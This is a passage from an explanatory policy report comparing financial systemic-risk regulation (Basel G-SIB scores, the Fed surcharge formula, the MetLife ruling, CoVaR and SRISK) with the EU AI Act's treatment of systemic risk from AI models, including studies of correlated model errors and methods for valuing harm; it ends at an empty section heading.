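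A firm's systemic importance can change even when the firm itself does not. The IMF, BIS and FSB expected that losses would be more closely correlated in a weak economy, when even the failure of a fairly unimportant firm could destroy confidence in others. They warned that a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic firms could cause regulators to overlook threats, and that very specific criteria would encourage firms to game them. They recommended assessing systemic importance by degree, with a good deal of judgement.

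### The Basel Committee's score

International bank regulators set a cutoff for systemic importance because a rule that imposes extra costs has to apply to identifiable banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, identifies global systemically important banks using a score based on five equally weighted categories.

| Category | What supervisors measure | Why it matters if the bank fails |
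|---|---|---|
| Size | The bank's total exposures | More customers and lenders are affected |
| Interconnectedness | Its lending to, and borrowing from, other financial firms | Losses spread to those firms |
| Substitutability | Its role in services such as payments | Other banks can't quickly take over the work |
| Complexity | Holdings such as derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Winding up the bank takes longer and costs more |
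| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Its claims and debts abroad | Authorities in several countries have to coordinate |

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets out how to calculate a bank's score under "method 1". The five categories contain twelve indicators. For each one, the bank divides its own amount by a worldwide total and multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. The twelve results are added to give the score. The worldwide total comes from a sample built around the 75 largest banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015). A score of 130, equivalent to a weighted average share of 1.3 per cent, makes a bank globally systemic.

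The score then places the bank in a bucket that determines its surcharge, the extra capital it must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a measure in which riskier loans count for more. The surcharge is 1 per cent for scores from 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points of score, up to 2.5 per cent for scores from 430 to 529. The next bucket has a surcharge of 3.5 per cent, and each bucket after that adds one percentage point. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the lowest surcharge means another €10 billion of capital.

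The Basel Committee says it measures a bank's importance by the damage its failure would do to the global financial system and the wider economy, not by how likely the bank is to fail. It describes this as a system-wide version of "loss given default", which is how much a lender loses if a borrower doesn't repay. Two banks with identical activities therefore get the same score even if one lends cautiously and the other recklessly.

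Regulators address reckless lending in other ways. The ordinary capital rules require more capital for riskier assets, and supervisors can act against a badly run bank of any size. But the score can't show which of the world's most important banks is closest to failure.

The score also depends on what other banks do. If a bank's competitors shrink while it stays the same size, its share of the worldwide total rises and it may enter a higher bucket. This makes sense for substitutability, because the competitors are less able to take over its work, but less sense for size, because the bank has no more customers than before.

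### The Federal Reserve's expected-impact formula

To decide how much extra capital a bank needs, regulators must estimate how much that capital reduces the bank's likelihood of failure, which a score based only on damage doesn't measure. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, credit the Basel Committee with developing the "expected impact" framework for this purpose. The Federal Reserve's 2015 paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* gives the most detailed public account of how a regulator applied it.

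The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large banks and to raise them with a bank's systemic importance. The Federal Reserve reasoned that a default probability that is acceptable for an ordinary bank may be too high for one whose failure would damage the whole financial system. It defined the expected loss from a bank's failure as

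*EL = LGD × PD*,

where *LGD* is the damage to the system if the bank defaults and *PD* is the probability that it does. It then chose a reference bank, which is large but not globally systemic, and required every globally systemic bank to hold enough capital to bring its expected loss down to that of the reference bank.

For example, if the reference bank has a 1 in 250 chance of failing each year and its failure would cost the economy $100 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. If a larger bank's failure would do four times the damage, its chance of failure must be a quarter as high, or 1 in 1,000, to give the same expected loss. If each extra 1.5 percentage points of capital divides the chance of failure by *e* (about 2.72), dividing it by four takes 1.5 × ln 4, or about 2.1 percentage points, which is the larger bank's surcharge.

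The Federal Reserve estimated how likely large bank losses are from the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banks between 1987 and 2014, measured as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets. It fitted a curve to the worst 5 per cent of results. On that curve, a bank has a 1 in 100 chance of losing at least 4.36 per cent of its risk-weighted assets in a year, and that chance falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for each additional 2.18 percentage points of loss.

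It then assumed that a bank fails when losses push its capital ratio down to a fixed point. A bank with 2.18 more points of capital can survive 2.18 more points of loss, so its probability of default is lower by the same factor. The surcharge is therefore

*k = 2.18 × ln(LGD of the systemic bank ÷ LGD of the reference bank)*.

By this formula, four times the damage requires a surcharge of about 3 points, and each doubling of the damage adds about 1.5.

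The point at which banks fail and the capital that all banks must hold both cancel out of the equation, so the Federal Reserve didn't have to estimate how likely any bank was to fail. It needed only the ratio between two amounts of damage and the rate at which extra capital makes failure less likely. This is a great advantage when failures are rare, but the formula only makes the expected harm from a giant bank no greater than that from the reference bank. It doesn't establish that the reference bank is safe enough.

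The formula also treats likelihood as a general relationship between capital and failure, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same score get the same surcharge.

### How much the result depends on judgement

The Federal Reserve replaced substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding in its main calculation of damage, called "method 2". This funding is money a bank borrows from large investors for short periods. These investors can leave quickly in a panic, and the bank may then have to sell assets at low prices that hurt other banks. A globally systemic bank must hold the higher of the surcharges calculated under the two methods.

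The Federal Reserve considered four reference banks. For JPMorgan Chase, the bank with the highest scores, they led to very different surcharges:

| Reference bank | Surcharge under method 1 | Surcharge under method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion of assets | 9.6 to 12.4 per cent | 6.0 to 7.7 per cent |
| A bank with $250 billion of assets | 5.7 to 7.4 per cent | 5.1 to 6.5 per cent |
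| The highest-scoring American bank that is not globally systemic | 4.2 to 5.5 per cent | 4.4 to 5.7 per cent |
| A hypothetical bank on the cut-off line | 2.5 to 3.2 per cent | 4.1 to 5.3 per cent |

Each range reflects the statistical uncertainty in the figure of 2.18, at 99 per cent confidence. Under method 1, the choice of reference bank matters far more than that uncertainty. The choice cannot be settled with data because it is a decision about how much expected loss the public should tolerate. The Federal Reserve chose the hypothetical bank on the cut-off line as the reference bank. It set that line at a score of 130 under method 1, in keeping with the international standard, and at 100 under method 2.

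JPMorgan's method 2 score of 857 corresponded to 8.57 times the reference damage, for which the formula gives a surcharge of 4.7 per cent. The final rule grouped scores into bands, and the surcharge for JPMorgan's band was 4.5 per cent.

For the very largest banks, the bands depart from the formula. Under method 2, the surcharge rises by half a point for every 100 points of score, however high the score, while under the formula it rises more and more slowly. If JPMorgan's score doubled to 1,714, its surcharge would be 6.2 per cent under the formula but 8.5 per cent under the bands.

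The Federal Reserve gave several reasons for fixed bands, including simplicity. Its data included very few losses large enough to make a well-capitalized bank fail, so the estimates were least reliable for the most dangerous banks. Government rescues had prevented some of the worst losses, and banks that failed dropped out of the data before their final losses appeared. The Fed also suspected that damage grows faster than the score, because selling a huge portfolio quickly depresses prices more than proportionally. The missing losses and the faster growth in damage both suggest that the formula understates the expected loss from the largest banks.

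However, reforms after the crisis had probably made large losses less likely than they were in the historical data. The Federal Reserve couldn't measure this effect or the opposing one, and assumed that they roughly cancelled out. It added that society is presumably risk-averse and would prefer the steady cost of more capital to a small chance of a very costly failure.

The Clearing House, a trade group for banks, criticised both halves of the formula in *TCH Publishes Research Note* (2016). It objected that the Federal Reserve had assumed damage to be proportional to certain features of a bank, without estimating the losses that the bank's failure would cause. It also found the relationship between capital and default very sensitive to the choice of sample. The group's members are subject to the surcharge, but the first objection is correct, since the Federal Reserve itself calls the proportional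 relationship an assumption. The objection doesn't show that the surcharges are too high, because they would need to be higher if damage grew faster than the score.

Regulators could instead weigh all of capital's costs and benefits to society, and raise requirements until one more percentage point would cost more than it saved. Equalizing expected losses across banks doesn't guarantee that result. If extra capital were very cheap, even the reference bank should hold more of it, and if capital made loans much more expensive, the largest banks might need less. The Federal Reserve considered this alternative but noted that every available method depended heavily on assumptions.

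In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changes that would leave the basic structure in place. Narrower bands would reduce the jump in the surcharge when a score crosses a boundary. Banks would also report yearly averages for some indicators, because they can currently lower their scores by shrinking certain activities around the end of the year, the kind of gaming that the 2009 warning described.

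### *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*

Insurers and other companies that aren't banks can also endanger the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Under section 113, the Council may do so if "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature or scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

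In December 2014, after more than a year of review, the Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, a large life insurer. It relied only on the first test. It assumed that MetLife was in material financial distress and examined how that distress would spread, without assessing how likely the distress was. It found two main channels. Firms that had lent to MetLife or done business with it could lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that it disrupted markets.

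MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance in two ways and had wrongly refused to consider costs.

The first departure concerned likelihood. The Council's guidance of 2012 had sorted its criteria into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability served to assess the effect of a company's distress on the economy. The other three served to assess the company's vulnerability to distress:

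- leverage, or how much it has borrowed;
- liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, which arise when a company may have to repay its debts before it can turn its assets into cash;
- existing scrutiny by regulators.

In its decision on MetLife, the Council used all six categories to assess only the effects of distress. American agencies may change their policies if they acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but the Council insisted that it had changed nothing.

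The second departure concerned magnitude. Under the guidance, a disruption threatened financial stability only if it would be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council had added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating how much they would lose, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The Council noted, for instance, that holders of $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses". It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that MetLife's creditors could keep if it didn't pay. If a bank has lent $10 billion against $9 billion of bonds and the bonds hold their value, it can lose at most $1 billion. The Council replied that creditors would sell such bonds and push down their price. That may be true, but the Council still hadn't estimated the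 size of the damage.

The case therefore involved both the chance that MetLife would get into distress and the chance that its distress would seriously damage the economy. These correspond to the likelihood of an incident and the likelihood of harm once an incident has happened. A regulator can reasonably assume the incident in order to study its effects, as engineers do when they ask what would happen if a dam broke, but it still has to work out who would be harmed and how badly.

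### The Council's defence

The Council argued that neither the statute nor its guidance required it to estimate the probability of distress, and that such a requirement would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. It also argued that the features that make a company vulnerable also make its distress dangerous to others.

Both arguments have some merit. Large financial companies fail too rarely for anyone to estimate the chance of failure precisely, and a regulator that had to prove that distress was likely might be unable to act until it was too late. Leverage affects both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, since a company that has borrowed heavily is less able to absorb losses and owes more to others when it fails. But an assessment of vulnerability needn't produce a precise number. The Council could have explained whether MetLife was more or less vulnerable than similar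 insurers, and why.

MetLife had argued that the statute required the Council to consider vulnerability, and that the Council had assumed worse distress than its own definition described. Collyer ruled more narrowly, accepting that the Council had authority to interpret the statute but holding that, because it had promised in its guidance to assess vulnerability, it could not drop that assessment without an explanation. The decision doesn't establish that every designation of a systemic company requires an estimate of likelihood.

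Collyer's ruling on costs may matter more for likelihood, although it concerned a different question. The statute requires the Council to consider ten listed factors and any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that the EPA could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary." Collyer applied the same reasoning to the Council and noted that it had never answered MetLife's claim that billions of dollars in regulatory costs could make the company more vulnerable to distress.

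A regulator that has to compare costs with benefits can hardly avoid estimating likelihood. For example, if an insurer has a 1 in 200 chance of distress each year, and one case of distress in ten does $400 billion of damage while the rest do none, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Supervision that halves the chance of distress would save $100 million a year on average, so it wouldn't be worth a cost of $300 million a year. If the chance of distress were 1 in 20, the same supervision would save $1 billion a year and be well worth the cost. The damage from a failure is the same in both cases, so an estimate of magnitude alone can't justify the cost.

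The Council filed its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that June but dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court ruled on these questions.

### The guidance from 2012 to 2026

Since the ruling, the Financial Stability Oversight Council has changed its position on likelihood with each version of its guidance. Its proposal for new guidance, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), sets out the history.

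| Guidance | Likelihood of the company's distress | Damage that counts as a threat | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Three of six categories assess vulnerability | "Significant damage" to the broader economy | No analysis promised |
| 2019 | Assessed as part of the benefits of designation | "Severe damage" to the broader economy | Benefits must justify costs |
| 2023 | No assessment | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | No analysis promised |
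| 2026 proposal | Assessed again, as in 2019 | "Severe damage", as in 2019 | Benefits must justify costs |

The Council made designation harder in 2019 and easier in 2023, each time by changing the thresholds for both likelihood and damage. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed assessments of cost and likelihood are consistent with both the 2019 guidance and the *MetLife* ruling. The Council took comments on the proposal until May 2026, and under the proposal the 2023 guidance applies until a final version replaces it.

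Under the proposal, the Council would try to quantify the likelihood of distress using market prices, company accounts or both. If it couldn't, it would assess similar evidence less formally, including the characteristics of companies that got into distress in the past. It would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely", because failures of financial companies are hard to predict. This answers much of the Council's old objection about false precision, since a rough estimate can inform a decision without having to meet a threshold.

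The Financial Stability Oversight Council would make this estimate assuming that the financial industry is under stress and the economy is weak. That is sensible, since a company's failure does the most damage in a crisis, but the result would not be a yearly probability. If an insurer has a 1 in 20 chance of distress in a crisis, and crises come once every 25 years on average, its yearly chance of crisis-related distress is 1 in 500. An analyst who treated the 1 in 20 as a yearly figure would overstate the benefit of supervision by a factor of 25. The proposal sets no time horizon. The Council asks the public to suggest one and to say how likely distress should be before it takes further action.

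### Why magnitude can come first

It makes sense to designate firms by magnitude and then set their requirements by both magnitude and likelihood. Extra capital makes a bank less likely to fail, so if regulators designated only banks with a high chance of failure, a bank could leave the group by raising capital and could then run it down until it qualified again. Raising capital changes the damage from a bank's failure much less, so magnitude is a steadier basis for designation. Some very safe firms do face extra requirements as a result, so it matters that regulators consider likelihood when setting those requirements.

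Whether the design is lawful depends on the statute. For banks, Congress set a size threshold for stricter standards, originally $50 billion of assets and now generally $250 billion, so the Federal Reserve doesn't have to show that a particular bank is likely to fail. For other companies, Congress told the Council to consider factors including leverage and reliance on short-term debt, both of which affect the chance of distress. But Congress also wrote that distress "could pose" a threat, which leaves room to designate a company whose distress is improbable. If Congress had written "is likely to cause" instead, the Council would have had to assess likelihood before designating any company, regardless of its guidance.

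## How far the comparison with finance holds for AI models

Bank regulators judge a bank's systemic importance partly by its ties to other banks, whereas the AI Act classifies a model mainly by what that model can do. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act has borrowed a financial term and misused it. Their argument has two premises:

1. Systemic risk is a property of interactions. It arises when one part of a system brings down others, or when many parts fail together.
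2. The AI Act locates systemic risk in single advanced models, because a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

The literature mostly supports the claim about interactions, though not every definition of systemic risk requires them. Among the definitions that Hacker and colleagues collect, one by Helbing (2013) requires "interdependent" failures that cascade through a network, but Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) call a serious accident at a nuclear plant a "systemic event". The official financial definitions are also based on disruption to financial services, which a single giant bank could cause.

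The claim about the AI Act is nearly right. The Act requires that a risk can spread along the value chain, and the Commission can consider how many businesses use a model, but connections alone never make a risk systemic. If ten thousand firms depend on an old model and it fails for all of them on the same day, the risk falls outside the definition unless the most advanced models make it significantly worse.

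Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in finance comes from inside the system, where dependencies between firms turn one failure into many, whereas under the AI Act it also comes from outside, from the way a model interacts with society. This contrast is a little too sharp, because financial scholars accept that an outside shock can start a crisis. They study how a shock spreads among firms, whatever started it.

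Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, had made a related complaint about the draft Act, that its "high-risk" category covered credit-scoring software that might discriminate against individuals but not AI that might destabilise the financial system. Hacker and colleagues cite this work and Kutterer (2024) for the views that the Act deals with risks below the level of a whole system and that the label "systemic risk" expresses precaution under uncertainty. Only Kutterer can be the source for the second view, because Keller and colleagues considered the law only up to February 2023, before legislators added the term.

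### Four levels of systemic risk from AI

Hacker and colleagues propose looking for systemic risk at four levels. The financial parallels in the last column are approximate.

| Level | How the harm becomes systemic | Example | Parallel in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model | A leading model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once | A payment system that every bank uses |
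| Several models | Different models fail in the same way or at the same time | Trading firms use models trained on similar data, and all sell together | Banks that hold similar mortgages |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what a model does | A recommendation algorithm rewards engagement and creates echo chambers | Forced sales that lower prices and force more sales |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing software repeats old biases when it allocates officers | Bank rules that rely on credit ratings |

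Under this scheme, a single model can still pose a systemic risk, but because it is widely used rather than because it is advanced. Hacker and colleagues judge whether a harm at any level is systemic by its scale, whether it damages a group or institution beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is hard to reverse, and how far complex connections let it spread. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. On their account, even an error this serious may not be systemic if such errors remain rare.

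Hacker and colleagues' scheme is broad, though. They apply it to large-scale discrimination, false statements by chatbots and the environmental effects of AI, and all three qualify as systemic risks. For the environment, they point to a feedback loop in which a hotter planet needs more cooling, which uses more energy. But the emissions of data centres mostly just add up, and no failure spreads from one data centre to the next. Hacker and colleagues, too, have moved from the financial meaning to a broader one. Their scheme also sets no minimum likelihood of harm.

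### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the Act can reply that a model behind thousands of products is a common exposure, like similar mortgages held by several banks. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to decide which patients to treat first, and each hospital's software has a 1 in 100 chance of a dangerous fault each year. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals are affected in a typical year. If all the software runs on the same model and the fault lies in that model, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that all 1,000 hospitals are affected at once. The average is still ten hospitals a year, but when the shared fault occurs, patients have no unaffected hospital to go to.

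Finance offers a precedent for harm from shared models. Keller and colleagues recall that before the crisis of 2007–09, international capital rules relied heavily on credit rating agencies, whose models misjudged the risks. So even banks that had never lent to one another were exposed to the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that helps explain this. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it makes the same errors.

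This reply shows that a single model can pose systemic risk in the financial sense. It doesn't justify the Act's focus on the most advanced models, because common exposure depends on how many people use a model and for what. It would better support a law that selected models by their reach.

Another reply is that a single misuse can be catastrophic without any cascade among AI models. One person with help from one model might release a pathogen that kills a million people while every other model works normally. The harm would still cascade, but through the population, as a blackout spreads through a grid. This possibility is a strong reason to regulate the model but a weaker reason to call the risk "systemic". The American state laws use "catastrophic" instead.

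Legislators may also define a term for their own purpose. The EU had already done something similar in the Digital Services Act, which selects platforms by their number of users. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, describes how the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that it should not be on the list of very large platforms. The legal scholar Palumbo treats systemic risk management under the two Acts as a distinctive approach within EU digital law, which suggests that it should be judged by its own aims.

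Hacker and colleagues report Palumbo's further concern that, while financial authorities work from fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators, the two digital laws leave more political discretion to actors with weaker democratic grounding. Readers who know the term "systemic risk" from finance may assume that the AI Act comes with similar indicators, but it doesn't.

The argument from interactions therefore supports adding to the AI Act more than removing anything from it. There is good reason to cover a model that could help someone start a pandemic, whatever the risk is called. Leaving out a simultaneous failure of older models in a thousand hospitals is harder to defend.

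### CoVaR and SRISK

Besides the Basel score, economists use market data to estimate a firm's part in a crisis. Two of the best-known measures are conditional value at risk (CoVaR) and SRISK.

Value at risk is a loss that a firm or market exceeds only with a stated probability, for example in 1 week out of 20. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular firm is in distress. Analysts usually compare it with the system's value at risk when the firm is in its normal state. Suppose that in 1 week out of 20, the system loses more than 4 per cent of its value when Bank A is in its normal state, and more than 10 per cent when Bank A is in distress. The difference of 6 percentage points is Bank A's contribution to systemic risk.

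This difference doesn't show that Bank A caused anything, so the word "contribution" overstates it. If Bank A is a small bank with the same mortgages as the other banks, its distress will coincide with large losses across the system even if its own failure would have little effect. CoVaR captures both contagion and common exposure but doesn't separate them.

SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis:

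*SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − L)*

Here *D* is the firm's debt, *W* is the market value of its shares, *L* is the fraction of that value the shares would be expected to lose in a crisis, and *k* is the share of its assets that the firm should hold as capital. Take a bank with debts of 900, shares worth 100, an expected loss of 0.5 and a required ratio of 0.08, with all amounts in billions of euros. In the crisis its shares fall to 50, so its assets are worth about 950. It should hold 8 per cent of that, or 76, as capital. It has only 50, so it is 26 short. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5 = 72 − 46 = 26.

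Before the crisis, the same bank has 20 more than it needs. It starts to run short once its shares fall by about 22 per cent.

Both measures assume that something has already gone wrong, much as the American regulators did with MetLife. CoVaR assumes distress at one firm, and SRISK assumes a crisis across the market. Neither measures how likely those events are, so a high SRISK does not mean that a bank is likely to fail soon.

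The rankings can also change when analysts change their assumptions, even if the banks themselves stay the same. With the same expected fall of 0.5 and the same required ratio, a second bank with debts of 600 and shares worth 50 lacks 25, so it ranks just below the first bank. If analysts expect its shares to fall by 0.6 instead, it lacks 29.6 and ranks above the first bank. If they keep 0.5 for both banks but set the required ratio at 4 per cent, the second bank again ranks above the first, because it has only just enough capital while the first has a surplus of 12.

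Prediction is harder still. Keller and colleagues describe how firms take excessive risks in a boom, when markets underprice those risks, and the danger emerges only in the downturn. High share prices raise *W*, which makes SRISK look reassuring while risk is building up. Keller and colleagues also quote economists who fear that AI systems for monitoring financial risk will concentrate on what is easy to measure and miss the dangers that market participants create by reacting to one another. The same concern applies to any measure that is estimated from past prices.

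### What an equivalent for AI would need

CoVaR and SRISK depend on data that banks and markets routinely produce. Some of these data have partial counterparts in AI.

| What financial measures use | Closest counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | None; perhaps one day the price of insurance against harm from a model | A developer's share price reflects its profits, not the harm that others suffer |
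| Balance sheets | Usage data: who uses a model, how often and for what | Usage has no common unit like the euro |
| Known exposures between firms | Dependency maps: which products run on which models and cloud services | A product's users may not know which model is behind it |
| Past crises | Incident reports, and tests of whether models make the same mistakes | There is no series of past AI crises from which to estimate losses |

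Usage data are probably the easiest to collect, since providers already know a lot about their customers. But the number of users is a poor measure of potential harm. A model that 50 grid operators use to balance electricity supply could do more harm than one that 10,000 florists use to write advertisements.

A regulator with a dependency map could apply the logic of SRISK by assuming that a model had failed and counting the essential services left without a substitute. If 1,000 hospitals rely on the same model and 400 could switch to another system within an hour, the shortfall is 600 hospitals. Like SRISK, this figure would measure the damage in an assumed crisis, not its likelihood. It would suit a sudden outage but not a subtle error that no hospital notices, and it would not apply to a biological attack.

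Such maps are incomplete even in finance, where supervisors have strong powers to demand information. Keller and colleagues note that the authorities have incomplete data on how far financial institutions depend on outside providers. These institutions largely buy AI from a small number of providers, and the paper names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and their Chinese counterparts as the dominant firms. It compares these providers to the plumbing of the financial system and warns that a bank may find no feasible alternative if one fails. AI providers may themselves rent computing from the same few cloud companies, so a bank that buys from two AI firms to be safe could lose both in a single outage.

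### Evidence that models fail together

Researchers don't have to wait for a crisis to test whether models make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Among the four, the correlation was 0.59 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral.

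By a standard formula, *N* copies with such a correlation, *ρ*, are equivalent to *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies together answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra nine copies do not appear to have improved accuracy.

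Choosing models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. With errors this correlated, the three models are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, some forecasts suggest that the models had seen the outcomes in their training data, which could distort the result.

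Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report a much larger test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
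| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. On the Stanford leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

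Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. Some of these rejections are correct, because an applicant with no relevant experience should do badly with every firm. But the simulation shows how a harm can become collective even when firms buy from different suppliers.

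Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such comparisons prove. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each model independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of the rest right. Their accuracy is still 80 per cent, but they agree on 76 per cent of questions. The extra 8 points come from differences in difficulty between the questions, not from any resemblance between the models.

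When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions in the same two leaderboards, most of the apparent excess correlations shrank sharply and some became slightly negative. They don't conclude that the models are independent, because researchers have to infer which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult. In a second experiment, a group of similar models appeared uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed it alone, but correlated when they added other kinds of model. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not determine which explanation was right for the Stanford data.

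Which baseline a regulator should use depends on the purpose. If 1,000 hospitals all misjudge the same rare disease on the same day, the harm is equally great whether their models share a flaw or the disease is hard to recognise, so the unadjusted figure is the better guide to how likely a joint failure is. The adjusted figure helps a regulator decide whether it is worth making hospitals use different models, since changing supplier won't help if the disease is simply hard to recognise.

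None of these tests measures harm. Exam questions have a fixed set of answers, and no doctor is there to catch a model's mistakes. Newer models have also overtaken many of those tested. More accurate models were found to make more similar errors, which suggests that progress won't by itself make errors more varied. But a correlation of 0.8 on forecasting questions is not the probability that two hospital systems will fail together.

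### Capital, safeguards and variety

Finance and AI also differ in what regulators can require. Financial regulators can require firms to hold capital, which absorbs losses after something has gone wrong, whether the cause was bad mortgages, fraud or a pandemic. They have to require enough capital, but they don't have to foresee the cause.

Safeguards on an AI model mostly act before harm occurs and target particular dangers. A filter that blocks requests for attacks on power grids doesn't block requests about pathogens, and if an attacker gets past it, the developer has no reserve that can absorb the deaths. Holding money or insurance to compensate victims would give the developer a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't stop a blackout from spreading.

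The nearest equivalent to capital is spare capacity among those who depend on the model, such as a hospital's generator, a second supplier, or nurses who can still prioritise patients without software. Like capital, it helps whatever the cause of the failure. But the AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which has little control over how many nurses a hospital keeps. Spare capacity may also shrink while everything is going well, and a bank that has dismissed its credit analysts can't quickly replace them. Keller and colleagues expect financial firms to use AI increasingly to replace systems that people supervise, rather than to complement them.

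Using a variety of models is another remedy drawn from finance. If half of the 1,000 hospitals used a different model with independent faults, a single fault would put at most 500 out of action. Keller and colleagues warn that regulation can reduce this variety, because rules written for AI may push developers towards similar systems. If one model is much better than the rest, variety also means that some patients get a worse one.

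Variety among models can increase the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and each model has an independent 1 in 100 chance of a weakness that lets someone use it to design a pathogen. The chance that at least one model has such a weakness is almost 1 in 10. A regulator that encouraged variety, as one might among banks, could make hospitals less likely to fail at the same time but a biological attack more likely.

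## Estimating the magnitude of harm

Regulators who want to compare two AI models, or two safeguards, need some idea of how much harm is at stake. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

An assessor first has to choose which harms to count. The state laws count only casualties and property damage, while the AI Act also covers harm to rights and to society as a whole. Studies of cyberattacks often count only financial losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) expresses each risk as expected economic damage per year. For an attack on a hospital, such an estimate would include the ransom, repairs and lost income, but it would omit the deaths of patients whose surgeons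 can't operate unless the assessor also assigns a monetary value to those deaths.

### Deaths, injuries and property in one unit

The state laws set two minimums for harm, 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. If these are equally serious, one casualty is equivalent to $20 million in property damage.

Governments have their own figures for such comparisons. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value reflects what people would give up for a small reduction in their own chance of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a measure that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and the measure would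 prevent one death on average.

By this standard, $1 billion equals about 70 deaths, so the two floors are fairly close if all the casualties are deaths. Official values for a death are also rough. Alaska's transport department used $12.5 million in 2024, and its *KABCO Values Effective April 1, 2024* (2024) also lists $7.5 million and $17.5 million for testing how much the choice of value matters.

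Injuries are a bigger problem because the state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, while Alaska's value for the most severe class of injury is $1.2 million, about a tenth of its value for a death. At that rate, 51 serious injuries amount to about $61 million, and it would take more than 800 to match the property floor.

The equivalence also changes over time, because the federal value rises with prices and incomes while the property floor is fixed. In 2012 the value was $9.1 million, so $1 billion would have matched about 110 deaths. The floors are still workable because meeting either one satisfies the definition. But an assessor who needs a single total for deaths, injuries and damage shouldn't use the statutes to convert between them.

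### Whether to put a price on rights

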